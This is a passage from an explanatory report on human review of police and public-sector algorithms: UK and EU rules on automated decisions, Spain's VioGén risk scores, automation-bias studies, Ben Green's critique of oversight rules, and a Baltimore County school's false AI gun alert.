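The rules for British police came from the same Directive, which the United Kingdom wrote into its Data Protection Act 2018 before leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the relevant sections, and the new ones took effect in February 2026. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* describes the parallel change outside policing, where four new articles replaced the rule in the British version of the GDPR.

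The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Token human involvement does not count, a point the Directive leaves to interpretation. But the Act does not specify how long a check must take or what the reviewer must see. Ministers may make regulations that count particular kinds of involvement as meaningful or not, so a government could tighten the test or make it ineffective.

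British law has become more permissive about decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Police previously needed a law that required or authorised any solely automated decision with a significant adverse effect. They now need such a law, or the person's explicit consent, only if the decision uses sensitive data, which includes face data that identifies someone. If it uses only other data, such as arrest records or number plates, they may let the machine decide as long as they tell the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and give them access to a human.

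Police may leave out those safeguards when necessary to protect an investigation, prevent crime or guard public or national security. A person must then be meaningfully involved in reconsidering the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, so the human check comes after the decision has taken effect. The exception makes sense for a covert inquiry, where a letter explaining the decision would warn the suspect, but the person affected may never learn that a machine made the decision.

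None of this lets a computer arrest anyone in England, because case law still requires the arresting constable to have reasonable grounds for suspicion. The change matters more for decisions that don't require a constable's suspicion, such as which people on a long list receive extra police attention.

### Who enforces the rules, and from when

Each EU country must have an independent authority to supervise police use of personal data, and most use their national data protection regulator. The authority must have access to all the data the police are processing and effective powers to correct breaches. The Directive gives a ban on the processing as an example of such a power. Anyone who thinks police have broken the rules can complain to the authority, and can go to court if it does not update them on progress within three months. They can also sue the police, or have a non-profit organisation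 bring the case for them.

People can also claim compensation for non-material damage, which could include the distress of a night in custody. This is more than Maryland's statute offers. The AI Act creates no right to compensation, so a person wrongly arrested because of a match would have to rely on national law implementing the Directive or on the ordinary law of false arrest.

For police uses of high-risk AI, the AI Act also requires a supervisor with the independence of a data protection authority. The maximum fines are €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice and €15 million or 3 per cent for a breach of a user's duties. Police forces may never face these fines, because the penalty rules, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, let each member state decide how far public bodies can be fined. One argument for exempting them is that a fine on a police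 force moves public money from one budget to another. But without fines, a supervisor depends mainly on its power to order changes or stop the system.

The AI Act's bans, including the limits on live facial recognition, have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission published guidelines on them that month, but these are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes on its page *Prohibited practices*. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action to enforce the bans, and described enforcement powers as scattered among many bodies. This may be starting to change, since in February 2026 the Czech lawyer Ondřej Preuss reported a first decision on biometric identification under the Act in *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice*.

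The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The delay covers Articles 14 and 26, which contain the two-person check, the 48-hour authorisation and the sole-output rule for searches of recorded images.

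Systems already on the market by then have more time to comply. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make them comply, unless a significant design change makes the duties apply sooner. New copies of an old model also count as existing systems, so a police force that buys an unchanged model in 2029 seems to have until August 2030. In the meantime, arrests that follow a search of recorded images depend on Article 11 and national law.

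### Two hundred matches a day

Suppose one trained officer in a face search unit receives 200 proposed matches a day from recorded images. The officer looks at each pair of pictures for ten seconds and approves it. Patrol officers then arrest the person without further inquiry. The day's checking takes 33 minutes.

A police lawyer would defend an officer's brief check of a face match as a human decision. The officer is trained, can refuse any match and will answer for mistakes. People compare faces quickly, and looking longer does not always improve the answer. If the software is nearly always right, a brief check for obvious mistakes may be a sensible use of the officer's time. The law sets no minimum number of seconds, and a court that invented one would leave police unsure which of their past decisions were lawful. Patrol officers, who are also human, must still decide whether to make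 each arrest.

The argument against treating the officer's check as a human decision is that the officer sees only the resemblance the software has already measured. In its passenger-data ruling, the EU Court of Justice wanted reviewers to ask whether the person might really be involved in a crime. Under SCHUFA, a machine's output can itself be the decision when the people who receive it nearly always follow it. Involving patrol officers does little to make the decision a human one if they know only that the unit has approved the match.

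The argument that the ten-second check is not meaningful is stronger. A short check can be meaningful for a narrow question, such as whether the software has confused a man with a woman, but this is the last check before someone loses their liberty. The workload does not explain the ten seconds either, because an eight-hour shift would allow nearly two and a half minutes per match. Even if a court accepted the check as meaningful, the arrest would still rest only on the software's output and a glance at it, which would break the AI Act's sole-output rule once that rule applies.

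| Rule | Does the ten-second approval satisfy it? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Directive, Article 11 | Probably not, unless a national law authorises the decision with safeguards | Now, through national law |
| AI Act, sole-output rule for recorded images | No, on a plain reading | December 2027, or by August 2030 for existing systems |
| AI Act, two-person check | No, unless the law exempts police | The same dates |
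| Britain's 2025 Act | Only if a court accepts it as meaningful involvement, or a law authorises the decision | Now |

The unit's records could help show whether the officer is really deciding. Suppose that one match in 20 is wrong and a careful reviewer would catch half the mistakes. That reviewer would reject about five matches a day and would have a day with no rejections only about once in 160 days. If the software were as accurate as London's live alerts, with one mistake in 200, the reviewer would still reject about ten matches in a month of 20 working days, and the chance of a month with no rejections would be less than one in 20,000.

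A supervisor who found 4,000 approvals and no refusals could be fairly sure that the officer was not checking the matches, without deciding how many seconds of review are enough. Some refusals would not prove that the officer was checking, because an officer could reject a few matches at random. The example is plausible because studies of Spain's VioGén risk scores have found that reviewers often leave the machine's answer unchanged.

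The result changes if approval only sends the name to a detective. The approval then has no adverse legal effect, and the ten seconds matter much less. The detective's later decision to arrest must satisfy the law instead, and it will if the detective has found, say, the suspect's fingerprints at the scene. If the detective has only looked at the same two pictures again, the original legal problem remains.

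## Spain's VioGén scores and experiments on how officers use machine advice

Since 2007, Spanish police have used software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Critics accuse officers of approving its scores without checking them, and the figure quoted most often is that officers leave the score unchanged in 95 per cent of cases. That figure could also mean that the scores rarely need correcting. Whether officers check the scores matters outside Spain too, because nearly every limit on police AI assumes that a person will notice when the machine is wrong.

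### How VioGén scores a case

When police learn of a possible attack, an officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, including whether the man used a weapon, made death threats or showed extreme jealousy, and whether the woman has said she wants to leave him. VioGén adds up the answers, giving some more weight than others, and converts the total into a risk level. Officers keep reassessing the risk with a second form while the case is active.

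*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, describes how researchers built an earlier version of the system. They took 3,907 women who had reported violence in late 2015 and followed their cases until April 2016, using 60 per cent of the cases to build the model and the rest to test it. The model gave extra weight to 13 indicators linked to homicide, such as death threats. The highest possible score was about 77. A score up to 9.4 meant "not appreciated", or no appreciable risk. Scores above that were low risk up to 21.9, medium up to 34.7, high up to 45.3 and extreme beyond that.

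The designers wanted the lowest cut-off to miss few dangerous cases and the number of women at each level to suit the resources police had for protecting them. Eticas concludes that the system gives only as many extreme scores as the police can afford. This is slightly overstated, because the cut-offs do not change as the system runs, so a budget cut would not change anybody's score. But a woman may fall just below a cut-off partly because the designers took police resources into account.

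Spain's current rules are in the Ministry of the Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), a protocol that took effect at the end of June 2025. They accompany VioGén-2, a new platform that police have used since October 2024, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The protocol abolished the "not appreciated" risk level because some women rated at that level had later suffered attacks, a few of them serious. Cases that would have received that rating now count as low risk.

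| Level | Share of active cases in 2021 | Main protection | Next assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87.1%, including 45.3% then rated "not appreciated" | A 24-hour police contact number, safety advice, visits or calls | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | 12.0% | Interview in person, occasional checks at home, work and the children's school | Within 30 days |
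| High | 0.8% | Possible police escort | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | 0.02%, about 14 women | Round-the-clock police protection | Within 72 hours |

The protection at each level is compulsory and includes the measures for the levels below. Police must complete the first assessment before the woman leaves the station, and must later tell her the level and the main reasons for it. When the older rules applied, Eticas interviewed 31 women, 35 per cent of whom had never learned their score.

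### What officers may change

Under the 2025 protocol the officer makes the final decision, whether or not they agree with the software. They may raise the risk level it assigns, but only because of signs that the form does not capture, and they may not lower it. The earlier rules also barred officers from lowering it. Both sets of rules do so because a mistaken reduction could lead to the woman's death, whereas an unnecessary increase wastes police time.

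For the man, a higher level brings more checks on whether he is obeying court orders, and an officer who thinks VioGén has overrated his risk has no authority to lower it. European law expects a meaningful reviewer to have that authority. For arrests, a one-way rule would have to run in the opposite direction, always letting officers discard a match but never letting them treat it as stronger evidence than it was.

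Eticas, AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* and a BBC report all quote the 95 per cent figure, but they rely on research from 2014, which predates both the form introduced in 2019 and the current protocol. Eticas could not measure the rate because the ministry never gave it access to the data. It also cites a 2020 study suggesting that officers followed the software more closely when the pandemic increased their workload, though it gives no numbers. Workload has grown since then. Police were following 101,962 cases in 2024, 22.3 per cent more than the year before, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*.

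The override rate also doesn't measure the influence officers have before the score appears. They decide whether a man's behaviour counts as extreme jealousy, and a few doubtful answers can move a woman from one risk level to another without an override. Over 80 per cent of the women Eticas interviewed described problems with the questionnaire. Many had to answer it soon after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Eticas found the women through a network of survivors, so they may not be typical. Under the new protocol, officers must check answers with witnesses, relatives and documents, and they have up to 72 hours to complete the definitive version.

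### Women killed after a low score

Lobna Hemid reported her husband to police in Madrid in 2022. An officer clicked through VioGén's 35 questions, the system rated her risk as low, and she went home without further protection. Police held her husband overnight, then released him. Seven weeks later he stabbed Hemid, 32, to death and killed himself.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, counted 247 women killed since 2007 after VioGén had assessed them. A review of 98 of these homicides found that VioGén had scored 55 of the women as negligible or low risk.

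Most women receive low scores, so many of the deaths will be among them even if the scores are informative. In 2021 the two lowest levels held 87 per cent of active cases. If the share was similar in the period the review covered, women rated medium risk or above were about five times as likely to be killed as women rated below it. Lesser harm also rose with the score. About 8 per cent of women rated negligible and 14 per cent of those rated low suffered further harm, although "negligible" was a bad name for a risk of about one in 12.

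Homicide is much harder to predict than another assault because it is so rare. Since 2019 VioGén has had a second scale for it, which its developers report flags 84 per cent of homicide cases and correctly leaves 60 per cent of the rest unflagged. Eticas counts 70,723 police reports of partner violence in the first half of 2021 and 21 killings, or about 30 killings for every 100,000 reports. Applied to 100,000 reports, the scale would flag about 25 of those 30 women and about 40,000 others, so only one flag in 1,600 would be right. In practice the share would be lower, since most of the women killed had never gone to the police. No officer could tell which 25 of the flagged women would be killed. The protocol sensibly uses the flag to tell the judge that the case may be lethal and to recommend a fuller assessment.

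Eticas tried to test VioGén's accuracy from public court records. It found 126 women whom partners had killed between 2009 and 2019 after an earlier police report, and 71 of them had no protection order. Eticas counts these as cases that VioGén underrated. But judges grant protection orders, so the figure reflects the whole system and doesn't show what score VioGén gave each woman. The audit's finding that VioGén underrates women without children also relies on protection orders. Six of 21 women without children had orders, compared with 48 of 100 mothers, and a gap that size would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

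In El Periódico de Ceuta's *El sistema VioGén, modelo de referencia internacional*, Spain's interior minister defended VioGén by arguing that ending an abusive relationship is a long process with many false starts, and that police cannot protect women without help from social services. He also promised that VioGén-2 would be more effective. The ministry's web page *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* mentions a board that evaluates fatal cases.

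The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who died in a house fire three weeks after VioGén rated her risk as medium. Police arrested her former partner. In a passage reposted by the charity Alliance for HOPE, a chief inspector told the BBC, "I'm not going to say VioGén doesn't fail – it does," but said that its calculation is usually adequate and that only the killer was to blame.

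Some of this defence is fair, since no score can guarantee safety. But outsiders cannot check the claim that VioGén works well. The psychologist in charge calls it a "simple algorithm" and declined to give AlgorithmWatch the formula. Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential audit, which never took place. It also says that most studies of VioGén come from people who helped to build it. The Star reports that repeat attacks have fallen overall, but there is no control group, because police cannot ethically leave some women unassessed for comparison.

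### What a 5 per cent override rate can mean

Suppose police in each of two cities assess 10,000 women, and in 500 cases the officer knows something that should raise the woman's risk level. In the first city, officers raise the level in exactly those 500 cases. In the second, they raise it for 500 women chosen at random, so only about 25 of the women who need more protection get it. Both cities have an override rate of 5 per cent. A third city also assesses 10,000 women but has better software, so only 100 need a higher level than the software gives them. Officers there raise the level for exactly those 100, so they make no mistakes and their override rate is 1 per cent.

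The override rate is therefore useless without an estimate of how many scores needed changing. Counting later attacks provides only part of that estimate, because raising a woman's risk level also changes the protection she receives. If she is safe a year later, the officer may have overestimated the danger, or the extra visits may have worked.

Four other comparisons would give clearer evidence:

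| What police could compare | If officers are deferring | If the tool is good and officers check it |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's own rating, recorded before seeing the score, and the final level | They often differ at first, and the officer gives way | They usually agree from the start |
| Training cases with a deliberately wrong score | Officers leave most of them alone | Officers correct most of them |
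| Later attacks on women whose level stayed the same, with and without a warning sign noted outside the form | More attacks where the officer noted a sign | Little difference |
| Overrides on busy and quiet shifts | Fewer when busy | About the same |

The first two would be the cheapest, and neither would put a woman at risk. Police could also ask officers why they do not raise a woman's risk level. Raising it from low to medium commits colleagues to extra checks, so a busy unit has a reason to accept the software's answer even when the officer has doubts.

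### Experiments on machine advice

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that automation bias, or too much deference to a machine, causes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when police leave a woman unprotected because her score is low. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output, as when police arrest an innocent man because of a face match.

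Much of the early research was on pilots, who sometimes relied on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. Later work found that people defer more to automated advice when a task is complex or they are short of time, and less when they expect to be held accountable for the result. Police work often involves all three conditions at once.

People can also trust a machine too little, especially after seeing it make mistakes. Dutch police dropped a tool for predicting violence in 2023 partly because nobody was sure whether officers still used it, according to NL Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (2023). Researchers have mostly found this aversion in forecasting, where even good predictions are often wrong. Automation bias is more common in diagnostic tasks, where a person could find the correct answer. VioGén's officers predict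 violence, so on this pattern they should be more sceptical of the machine than face examiners, whose task is diagnostic. That makes the officers' low override rate harder to explain.

In 2020 Howard and colleagues found that telling people the result of an earlier face comparison shifted their judgement of whether two pictures showed the same person. Detroit requires a second examiner and a supervisor to approve each match, but their agreement adds less than it seems to if they know what the first examiner decided. A department could hide the first answer from the second examiner, or mix in pairs of pictures that it knows show different people.

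The other experiment, by Selten and colleagues in 2023, tested Dutch police officers and found that they trusted advice that matched their own judgement. Officers would therefore probably reject absurd advice, but they could still accept a mistaken match to a look-alike, who can fool the officer as well as the software. The finding also offers another explanation for why officers accept VioGén's score in 95 per cent of cases. They may already have reached the same view, perhaps while filling in the form.

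Evidence from police at work suggests that officers trust machine advice too much. In an early London trial of live facial recognition, officers judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were. This year's inspection in England and Wales found that investigators acted on matches without enough corroboration.

### A child-welfare hotline with the wrong scores

The clearest field evidence on whether people notice a wrong score comes from a software fault in a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 the tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the child will have to leave home or that somebody will report the family again. If the predicted risk of leaving home is high enough, the tool labels the case mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's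 approval not to investigate it.

For a time the tool misread some of its data, often as zeros, and showed workers scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what workers did. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers used the tool. The share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent, but among cases that deserved the mandatory label it rose from 58 to 71 per cent. But they did not follow it blindly. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. They seem to have been right, since more than half of the underrated families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Workers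 were about as likely to investigate a case that deserved the mandatory label even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it wrongly labelled mandatory. The nine-point difference shows that they sometimes noticed the error. Some investigations of wrongly labelled families may still have been justified, because a wrong score does not prove that a child was safe.

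That asymmetry limits what police can learn from the study. Workers mostly corrected omission errors, where the machine underrated a danger, and VioGén's rule lets officers correct the same kind. A wrongful arrest is a commission error, and the evidence that people correct those is much weaker. An earlier study of Maryland judges is more encouraging, because they tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, though they were more likely to accept mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

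De-Arteaga and colleagues think the hotline workers did well partly because they could hear the caller's account and look up the family's full records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived. An officer using VioGén is in a similar position, having interviewed the woman and perhaps visited the scene, whereas a face examiner has only the two pictures that the software has already compared.

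The hotline workers rejected a third of mandatory labels, although each rejection needed a supervisor's approval. VioGén's officers, who also have plenty of their own information, changed one score in 20. This difference makes it somewhat more likely that Spanish officers defer too much to the score. The comparison is rough, because Spanish officers could only raise a level and hotline workers were also weighing things that their score did not measure, such as recent investigations of the same family.

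### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that evidence like the hotline study is the exception. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments use algorithms for serious decisions although the algorithms make mistakes, treat some groups worse and ignore individual circumstances.
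2. Laws and policies allow this on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
3. People cannot reliably provide that oversight.
4. The condition therefore makes a flawed tool look safe without making it safe.
5. It also moves the blame from the people who chose the tool to the person who used it.

The claim about the law is based on 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, though none of those seven defines it precisely. Britain's 2025 Act has not settled the definition, because it leaves the details to ministers.

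Most of the dispute is about whether people can judge machine advice well. Green cites studies in which people rejected accurate advice and accepted bad advice. Training reduced automation bias but did not remove it, and explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong. More overrides do not necessarily mean better decisions. When judges in several American jurisdictions overrode risk scores, they often did so to detain people whom the tool would have released, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

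Green acknowledges the hotline study but contrasts it with research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. Together, these findings suggest that people can correct a machine when they have good information of their own and time to use it, and that many oversight rules guarantee neither. This claim is weaker than Green's, but it still implies that a ten-second check of a face match is inadequate.

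A rule that a human must decide depends entirely on that person's ability to judge the software's output. A rule requiring independent evidence depends on it less, because a detective who must find a fingerprint or phone record before an arrest need not know whether the software is any good. Supervisors still have to recognise what counts as independent, but that is easier than judging whether two similar faces belong to the same man.

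The same distinction answers a problem Green finds in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score that cannot change a sentence is useless, while one that can must be good enough to do so. This dilemma applies to sentencing but not to a strict "lead only" rule, because detectives can use a face match to decide where to look without adding it to the grounds for arrest.

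Green discusses blame using the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. The three companies behind the face recognition system blamed the police for a poor investigation, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" work and disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green argues that the chief and the companies bore more responsibility because they put the system into use. The detective still made bad decisions, and a city can hold all of them to account. But the worry that officers will be blamed for systems they don't control is reasonable in the case of VioGén, because the Spanish protocol makes each officer responsible for accepting or raising the score, while the ministry keeps the formula secret and does not let officers lower it.

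Green would shift the burden to agencies, which would have to justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human check works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not start without approval. Green also sees promise in asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's answer, since this has improved results in experiments.

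The main difficulty is cost, because most American police departments are too small to run a trial of their own reviewers. A state or national body could run one trial for all of them, using real cases with known answers and some deliberately wrong outputs. This would be easier in Spain than in most countries, because the Spanish ministry already holds the records of more than seven million assessments.

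## Baltimore County: a false gun alert and an armed response

In October 2025, school safety staff in Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewed an AI gun alert, saw that it was wrong and rejected it within about two minutes. Seventeen minutes later, police arrived, pointed guns at the 16-year-old in the picture, Taki Allen, and handcuffed him. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Ben Green doubts that people can reliably catch such errors. The staff caught this one, but word of the rejection never reached the officers who answered the call.

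### From the camera to the stop

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches footage from ordinary security cameras for guns. Baltimore County's school board approved a $2.7 million contract with the company in August 2023. The district had tried metal detectors in three schools and found them hard to staff and too expensive, at about $132,000 per entrance, according to WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023).

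Two groups of people are supposed to check an alert before police hear of it. Omnilert's monitoring staff review alerts first and discard most of them. They send the rest to the district's safety office, which validates or cancels each one and calls the police only if it validates it. Principals and other staff receive the same messages, but only "for awareness", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

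On 20 October Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends, waiting for a lift home from football practice. The times below come from the district's statement, except the dispatch time, which comes from the students' lawsuit as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | Omnilert's software and monitoring staff | Flagged an object in Allen's hand and sent out an alert |
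| 7.05 to 7.06 | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police sergeant | Looked at the images and cancelled the alert |
| 7.17 | The school's principal | Reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school |
| After 7.17 | The school resource officer | Called the local precinct, because school hours were over |
| 7.21 | Police dispatch | Sent officers |
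| 7.23 | The first officer | Arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

The students allege that at least six police cars came, and that officers made all four of them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. The principal's letter to families, quoted in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, mentioned a search of only one person. Nobody found a gun. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that, according to the lawsuit, one officer thanked the boys for not running away and added, "that would have been a real problem".

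According to the Baltimore Banner, a local news site, Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident and published a report that November. It concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. The usual summary, that the software mistook a crisp packet for a gun, is therefore slightly too simple. A company spokesperson also blamed the lighting on the bag. Police showed Allen the image, and he did not think it looked like a gun.

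### Where the cancellation got lost

The cancellation went out as a second message to the 15 people who had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video, paused it and enlarged the picture. She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general found that anyone zooming in on a phone could miss the second text in the same way.

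Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the principal overrode the cancellation, and asks whether she had the authority. If the principal's account is right, she did not know about the cancellation. Under the district's procedure, she should have contacted the central safety office, and one call there would have ended the matter. She did try to reach safety staff, but it is unclear whether that was before or after she contacted the school officer.

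The rejection failed when she messaged the school officer. Until 7.17 the alert was in Omnilert's system, where anyone could look up its status. The students allege that she sent the officer a screenshot, which would have shown the boy and the object but not the reviewers' decision. After that, nobody could recall the alert by cancelling it in Omnilert. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's broader finding that the district loses control of alert notifications once police are involved.

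According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises a report by the technology site Ars Technica, the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. If so, her doubt had also been lost by the time the first officer arrived expecting an armed person.

Engel asks why none of the ten police recipients corrected the officers on their way to the school. The most likely explanation is that the cancellation went to named individuals, while the school officer's call reached the precinct as a new report. Those who had seen the cancellation had no reason to expect a call about the same boy 11 minutes later.

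Denise Green's case in San Francisco depended on whether an officer could assume that somebody had checked a number plate. In Baltimore County somebody had checked the image, but the officers would have been safer not to assume anything. They may still have a reasonable legal defence, because a fellow officer had reported a gun at a school. That defence looks weaker for handcuffing Allen's three friends, because the alert was about an object in his hand.

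### Four accounts and a lawsuit

Omnilert said at first that its system had "operated as designed", because it had detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. The school superintendent, Myriam Rogers, agreed that the program had done what it was supposed to do. Police told The Baltimore Banner that their response had been appropriate and proportionate to the information they had.

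Each of these statements may be true of the organisation that made it, but together they describe a system in which every part worked and a boy was still handcuffed. By November 2026 Omnilert had changed its tone. It apologised to the students for the fear they felt, said the incident should not have happened and argued that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

Allen went into therapy and avoided the benches where police had found him. His grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes racial bias played a part. All four boys are Black. The inspector general found no evidence of bias, reasoning that the software looks at moving objects and ignores race and gender. But software that ignores race can still make more mistakes with some people than others, for instance if a camera captures dark hands less clearly in poor light. Only a comparison of false alerts by group would show whether this software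 does. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer because it depends on the principal's judgement.

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train executives and police twice a year. Investigators could not confirm the claim that principals had training before the system went live, because they received no attendance records. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators and police that November.

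A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, police also responded to an Omnilert alert at Parkville High School. According to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*, students had to move while officers searched the building, and there was no weapon. That alert apparently followed the normal procedure, so clearer cancellations would not have helped.

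On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. They want damages and an order stopping the schools from using Omnilert or any comparable system until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the civil rights group that represents them. The court has not yet ruled on any of the claims.

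### How often the alerts are wrong

There appears to be no published independent test of how many visible guns these detectors catch and how often they raise false alarms. Omnilert promised greater accuracy when it announced the third version of its software, but an unmeasured improvement doesn't help a school decide how far to trust an alert.

The best figures come from the inspector general. *What is Omnilalert?*, a Newsweek overview (Matthews, 2026), reports that Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96 per cent of what the software first flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to Baltimore County's schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required anyone to notify the police. Together, these figures imply that fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects was a matter for the police.

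The lawsuit alleges on this basis that more than 99 per cent of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that some of them involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the software was not simply wrong each time. But a call to the police does not prove that there was a gun, as the Parkville case showed, so the share of alerts with a real gun could be well below 1 per cent.

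When guns are rare, only a low share of alerts should be expected to be true, even if the software is very good. Suppose that a school district's cameras film people holding an object 10 million times a year, and that five of those objects are real guns. If the software catches four of the five and wrongly flags one harmless object in 2,000, it will raise four true alerts and about 5,000 false ones. The example is plausible, since Engel's figure of 12 false positives a day in Baltimore County would come to almost 4,400 a year.

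| Who or what has checked the image | True alerts | False alerts | Chance that an alert is a real gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software alone | 4 | 5,000 | 0.08% |
| The software, then a reviewer who rejects 99% of false alerts and no true ones | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| The same reviewer, with software that makes a tenth as many false alerts | 4 | 5 | 44% |

Even in the last row, police who respond to a validated alert are slightly more likely to find a harmless object than a gun. The cause is the same as with live facial recognition alerts in London, where the share of false alerts depends on how many wanted people walk past.

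According to the lawsuit, the software gave Allen's image a 90 per cent probability. That number probably measures how closely the image resembled the pictures of guns on which Omnilert trained the software. If nine in ten such alerts were real, Baltimore County's schools would have found hundreds of guns. But a principal who reads "90 per cent" on a phone will naturally take it as the chance that a student is armed.

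Twelve alerts a day for two years is almost 8,800, and if each went to 15 people, they received about 130,000 messages in total. The Kenwood stop is the only publicly known case in which one of those people revived a cancelled alert. Training can't make people much more careful than one mistake in 130,000, so sending fewer messages is the better remedy. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends its alerts only to its security team, not to principals, The Baltimore Banner reported.

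These figures do not include guns that the cameras miss. In January 2025 a student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl at Antioch High School in Nashville, which used Omnilert. The system did not detect his handgun, although it did react to the guns of police who arrived later, according to Futurism's *School's $1 Million AI Gun Detection System Fails to Detect Weapon*. Omnilert's chief executive said the gun had not been visible to the cameras. That is a fair defence, but it shows a limit of the system, since people who bring guns to school usually hide them. An injured student sued the company in May 2026.

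Schools cannot eliminate both false alarms and missed weapons by adjusting a detector's settings. In *Schools Turn to AI to Detect Weapons*, Blad (2023) reports that administrators who use a different technology, walk-through weapon scanners, said making the machines less sensitive would cut false alarms but might let real weapons through.

### What an alert should tell an officer

A message about a possible gun should first state whether a person has reviewed the image, what they decided and when. This status should also appear in the picture itself, so that a screenshot includes it, and the link in a cancelled alert should open on the cancellation instead of the video. A hypothetical message might read, "Software alert, 7.04. Cancelled 7.06 by school safety office: not a weapon." If the principal's screenshot had included that line, the school officer would have had no reason to call the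 precinct.

Cancellations also need to reach the police dispatcher, the one person certain to hear about every armed response. Before officers draw their weapons, the dispatcher should tell them that the report comes from a camera image, how old it is, whether anyone at the school has seen a gun, and whether the safety office has confirmed the alert. The students allege that the officers at Kenwood had the picture and did not look at it first. A short radio message can inform officers who may not be able to study a photograph in a moving car.

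The argument against extra checks is that they take time, and in a real shooting a delay can lead to more deaths. Omnilert advertises verification in as little as three seconds and a response two seconds later, which may include locking doors and dispatching police. It calls a missed gun the worst possible outcome. David Riedman, who maintains a database of school shootings, told Ars Technica that he had never seen a school shooting in which notification was too slow, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. But his observation doesn't refute the case for a detector, which is that it might raise the alarm before the first shot, when nobody else has.

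The need for speed is a good reason to keep the check short. At Kenwood, the safety staff needed about two minutes, while the route that bypassed them took 19 minutes from the alert to the first officer's arrival, which would have been much too slow if the gun had been real. A dispatcher can also send cars at once and call the safety office while the cars are on the way. The two minutes between dispatch and arrival at Kenwood would probably have been enough to learn that the alert had been canceled.

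Omnilert's rule that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled needs one exception. Reviewers will sometimes cancel an alert about a real gun, so a principal who recognises a gun in the picture must be free to call the police. She should also tell them that the safety office disagreed, so that the officers know both opinions when they approach.

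## United States immigration enforcement: detention scores and face matching by phone

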